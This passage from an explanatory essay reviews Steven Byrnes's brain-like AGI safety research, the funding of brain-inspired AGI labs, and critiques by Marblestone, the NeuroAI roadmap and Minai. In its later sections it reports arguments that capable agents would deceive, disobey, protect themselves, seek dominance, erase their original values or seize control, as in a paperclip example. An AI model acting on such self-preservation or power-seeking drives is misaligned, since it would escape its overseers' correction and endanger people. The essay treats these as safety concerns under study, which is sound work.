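The Astera Institute also wants to build a brain-like AGI. In February 2026, its co-founder Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, committed more than $1 billion to the project over ten years (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). George, who leads the project, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier started a company with Hawkins to model the cortex. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint For AI* (2026), a Forbes article republished by QOSHE, reports that McCaleb has pledged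 $600 million for neuroscience and that George hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of the year. The neuroscientists plan to record brain activity in mice navigating mazes, and later in monkeys and people.

Astera therefore employs Byrnes to prepare for brain-like AGI and a much larger team to invent it. The AGI project will spend about $100 million a year. Byrnes guesses that safety funders give less than $1.5 million a year to all technical alignment research unrelated to language models. If he is right, Astera alone will spend more than 60 times as much on building this kind of AI as those funders spend on aligning it.

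McCaleb expects a brain-like design to be safer. He told Forbes that if AI works more like the human brain, "there's a better chance we can understand it". Byrnes gives several reasons for doubt in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. A charismatic salesperson relies on thousands of habits that nobody can put into words, and an AGI's model of the world would have millions of entries that changed as it learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to study those entries would lose to a less careful competitor. People also understand one another largely because they share the same drives, so McCaleb's argument is weaker for a machine with a human-like cortex but different drives.

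Byrnes and McCaleb also disagree about secrecy. Byrnes keeps some of his ideas about the cortex to himself, while McCaleb believes that spreading AGI research across the field works better than "locking insights away". Astera does promise on its *AI Safety* page, though, to weigh possible harms before releasing code or results. It also argues that if one brain-like approach were found to be much riskier or safer than others, that could steer the whole field. The only current focus it lists is Simplex, a project developing a theory of how networks organize information internally. That theory could help Byrnes indirectly, since both of his plans require programmers to find particular concepts inside an AI.

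Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that David Silver raised over $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through trial and error without imitating human data. Silver co-wrote the reward scheme that Byrnes called a snake pit. Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs raised a similar sum to build AI that learns how the physical world works. Like Astera's project, both could count as brain-like in Byrnes's sense without copying the brain closely.

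This money makes his scenario more plausible than it was in 2022, but one part of it less so. He expected the crucial work to come from toy experiments that few people were watching, but safety researchers now know where to find several of the most likely inventors.

### Marblestone's "sweet lesson"

Marblestone has done more than anyone else to bring Byrnes's ideas to neuroscientists. The title of his Asterisk essay, "The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience", refers to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the argument that simple methods with enormous computing power beat designs that imitate human thinking. Marblestone accepts this for network structure and learning rules, but he thinks researchers can still learn from the brain what training signals an AI should learn from. In 2016 he had proposed that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes's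 thought assessors are a possible explanation of how such signals could attach to ideas that nobody is born with.

Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. In Byrnes's account, a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as in a play fight. Researchers have found circuits for this by tickling rats. A baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo. As the child grows, a predictor learns which other situations combine safety with a little danger, so an awkward remark at dinner can eventually trigger the same circuit.

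A 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues makes this kind of learning more believable. They gave a program a built-in detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and the program used those events to learn what hands look like. Since people usually look at what their hands are doing, it could then learn to judge where a person is looking. The program had used a crude innate signal to learn a concept that the signal did not contain. However, the concept was visual, and the model does not show that friendship or shame can develop in the same way.

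Marblestone wants neuroscientists to map the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. They could then study which predictors each species has, and what simple signals a brain needs before it can learn a concept such as friendliness. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that a mother's instincts, which let a baby control someone far more capable than itself, might be a model for safe AI. With a map of the circuits, researchers could study that idea systematically.

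He acknowledges that testing Byrnes's hypotheses without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition", and that making the map would take several very large projects, new research groups and more than a few years. If the map took ten years, and brain-like AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time within the 5-to-25-year range that Byrnes considers probable, there would be a 75% chance of the map being ready first. Someone would still have to turn it into a reward function.

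Marblestone also concedes that if large language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety. The mapping might still be worth its cost because, unlike Byrnes's work on reward functions, it could have a second use in studying addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, which may all involve faults in the same circuits.

### How the NeuroAI roadmap rates the idea

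Marblestone is also one of 15 co-authors of a much longer survey, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024). The survey compares eight routes from brain science to safer AI and favors those that would improve safety without making AI much more capable.

| Route | What researchers would do | Main benefit they hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory systems | Model how brains see and hear, and copy what makes them hard to fool | Robustness in unfamiliar situations |
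| Digital twins | Train simulated animals on recordings of brain activity and behavior | A simulated mind with human or animal safeguards |
| Biophysical models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and its neurons' activity | The same |
| Cognitive architectures | Scale up existing mathematical models of human reasoning | The same, and easier checking |
| Brain data | Fine-tune AI systems on recordings from brains | AI that does what people mean |
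| Evolutionary curriculum | Train agents in stages that resemble evolution | The same |
| Loss and reward functions | Work out what the brain's learning rewards and penalizes | The same |
| Neuroscience methods | Use them to examine artificial networks | Easier checking |

Byrnes's proposal falls mainly under loss and reward functions. Mineault and colleagues describe it for neuroscientists who may not know the AI safety literature, and call it "a valuable synthesis and accessible introduction". They do not rate it separately because it overlaps with other proposals, but they call the whole route "promising yet challenging".

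The work is hard largely because human rewards are more complicated than the ones in textbooks. Water is rewarding only while a person is thirsty, but food keeps some of its appeal after a meal, perhaps because the body can store fat but not water. Rewards also change with a person's age and the people around them, so no single reward function describes even one person for life.

Mineault and colleagues consider three ways to find the reward function, including tracing the wiring that leads to dopamine neurons and inferring rewards from behavior. The second method, called inverse reinforcement learning, is difficult because many different rewards can explain the same behavior. For example, a child who avoids the dentist might dislike the pain, the smell or the waiting. Current versions of the method also work only for simple problems.

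Or researchers could calculate rewards from dopamine itself. If dopamine reports the prediction error δ, the learning rule from the dentist example can be turned around:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

On the child's second visit, the error when the pain came was −5, the drill's score was −5 and nothing followed, so r = −5 − 5 − 0 = −10, the reward the example assumed. On the third visit, the error was −2.5 and the score was −7.5, which again gives −10. In a real brain, researchers would also have to measure the scores, and different dopamine neurons carry different signals. Byrnes's model would make this harder still, because it has many predictors and departs from the textbook rule.

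Mineault and colleagues are skeptical of another common approach, which compares artificial networks with brain recordings to discover what the brain was trained to do. Scores on a leading benchmark for vision stayed nearly flat for six years. In one study of people listening to podcasts, a network trained to predict the next word matched their brain activity no better than one trained to translate German into English. Since those listeners spoke only English, a good match doesn't reveal what their brains were trained to do.

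This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read the brain's goals from activity in the cortex, but less of one for Byrnes, who wants to study innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Mineault and colleagues say that data on such internal rewards are scarce but have been very valuable where they exist, as in songbirds, flies and some rodents.

The atlases of mouse cell types came out in 2023, before the roadmap. The 2025 study of mouse neurons that control the need for company and Chen and Macosko's 2026 comparison of brain regions are newer. They support the idea that the steering part of the brain evolved many specialized circuits, but neither comes close to providing a formula that a programmer could use.

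### Do AI researchers expect current methods to be enough?

The best-known survey on whether scaling up current approaches will produce AGI comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reported in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely. The margin of error is about four percentage points, but who chose to answer is a bigger concern, since academics may be more doubtful about scaling than the people who do it.

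The survey is also old for this field. Respondents answered before AI's mathematical results of 2026, and some have probably changed their minds since, as Dwarkesh Patel did. The survey supports preparing for something other than larger language models, but it gives no evidence about whether the alternative will resemble a brain.

The more recent evidence is individual opinion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still requires one or two big ideas, according to Transformer. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Forbes in January 2026 that he expected "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" instead of one sweeping change. His view is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's, because many medium-sized steps would give people more warning than the discovery of a simple core.

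Hassabis's estimate is enough to justify some hedging. If there is a 50% chance that a big idea is missing, and a 20% chance that the missing idea leads to a brain-like design, the chance of brain-like AGI is 10%, the same figure the skeptic used in the earlier calculation.

### Verdicts on the bet

Marblestone gives the clearest case for the work as a hedge, and it doesn't require believing that brain-like AGI will come first. He told Transformer that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". Like Byrnes, he thinks language models get a head start from human text that an agent learning only from experience would lack. He thinks the world may therefore have "dodged a bullet" by commercializing language models first. If he is right, the danger will return when someone succeeds with the other approach, which several well-funded groups are trying to do.

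Others respect the work but would put most of the effort elsewhere. Herd expects extended language models to come first and argues in *My research agenda and work* that they are therefore the most important kind of AI to align. Herd works with Byrnes and found the error in his draft, so he understands the work well. Transformer's reporter thinks language models are increasingly likely to cross some threshold of general intelligence before any rival does, now that companies are using AI to improve AI.

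Supporters as well as critics have doubts about the neuroscience. Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details". Byrnes told Shapira that he would probably flunk a neuroscience quiz because his answers would be wrong according to the textbooks "but correct according to me". These doubts affect some parts of the program more than others. The sketch of human compassion fails if thought assessors do not exist, but programmers would still need a reward function for any reinforcement learner they built, regardless of how the brain works.

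In *Position Paper* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, doubts the whole program's methods but likes its direction. He finds the roadmap's proposals "rather ambitious" and thinks detailed digital twins of people, or even of rodents, will be prohibitively difficult. He still thinks AGI should have a brain-like structure and brain-like drives, because people and machines could then understand each other better.

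### Whether human-like drives would be safe enough

Minai argues that nobody can fully align an AGI, even in principle, because the autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning that a useful agent needs also let it deceive and disobey. A robot attendant in a nursing home, for example, would need all these abilities, because it would be useless if it asked for instructions in every unexpected situation. He therefore proposes a lower standard, "bounded alignment", in which the agent's behavior is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. We expect about the same of well-behaved people and trained animals.

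Whether this standard is good enough depends on how much the agent does and how much harm one mistake can cause. Suppose 99.99% of an agent's decisions are acceptable. A person who makes 100 consequential decisions a day would make a bad one about every 100 days, while a fleet of AGIs that makes a million a day would make 100 bad ones daily. Society can usually recover from one person's lapse, but it might not recover if one of the fleet's bad decisions were to seize control.

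Minai's claim does not refute Byrnes, because an AGI aligned in Byrnes's sense could still make mistakes. The two disagree more directly about which drives an AGI can do without. Minai thinks any successful agent needs an urge for self-preservation, and that this urge leads to others, such as a drive for dominance. Byrnes hopes to leave out the harmful drives, but he expects a capable planner to protect itself even without an urge for self-preservation, as a means to its other goals.

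To make good values last, Minai would teach them in stages from the beginning, before the agent can cause worse trouble. He compares current practice to civilizing an adult who was raised by wolves. But he also warns that an agent could erase its "factory settings" over a long life of learning. Early teaching doesn't solve that problem, which Byrnes's Plan 1 also faces.

Mineault and colleagues raise a simpler objection. Humans fight wars, favor their own groups and are easy to manipulate, so a faithful copy of a human mind would have those faults too. Even identical twins can lead very different lives, which suggests that the right drives would not guarantee the right character. Like Byrnes, Mineault and colleagues recommend copying only selected features.

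They are more hopeful than Byrnes about what those features could achieve. In the familiar story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, they suggest that a drive like thirst would help, because each additional paperclip would bring less reward. The AI would then have no motive to make endless paperclips, but it might still have one to seize power, since an agent that wants only a modest supply could take control of the factory to make sure the supply never stops.

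### Praise and results

Shapira introduces Byrnes's writing as "incredibly brilliant and thorough" and agrees with nearly all of it. His praise is good evidence that the posts are clear and persuasive, but poor evidence that the neuroscience is right, because he shares Byrnes's pessimism about AI and says that neuroscience is not his field. A reader of the 2025 review also admired how clearly Byrnes had laid everything out.

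The experts' praise is more informative but less independent than it looks. Marblestone, who called the work a "remarkable synthesis", comments on Byrnes's drafts and helped write the roadmap that used the same word. Byrnes also helped Chen and Macosko, whose cell counts are the best outside support for the two subsystems. A good synthesis can change which experiments people do, and this one seems to have done so within this small circle, though it is not yet a discovery.

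Byrnes makes no larger claim himself, and told Shapira, "I don't claim to have a viable plan as of right now." Since then he has developed Plan 2 in more detail, though he expects it to fail, and he has not produced a reward function that anyone has tested in an agent. George's team at Astera will have to choose a reward function for any agent of this kind that it builds. If the team asks Byrnes for one, his ideas will have reached their intended audience, and he will have to explain what he still doesn't know.
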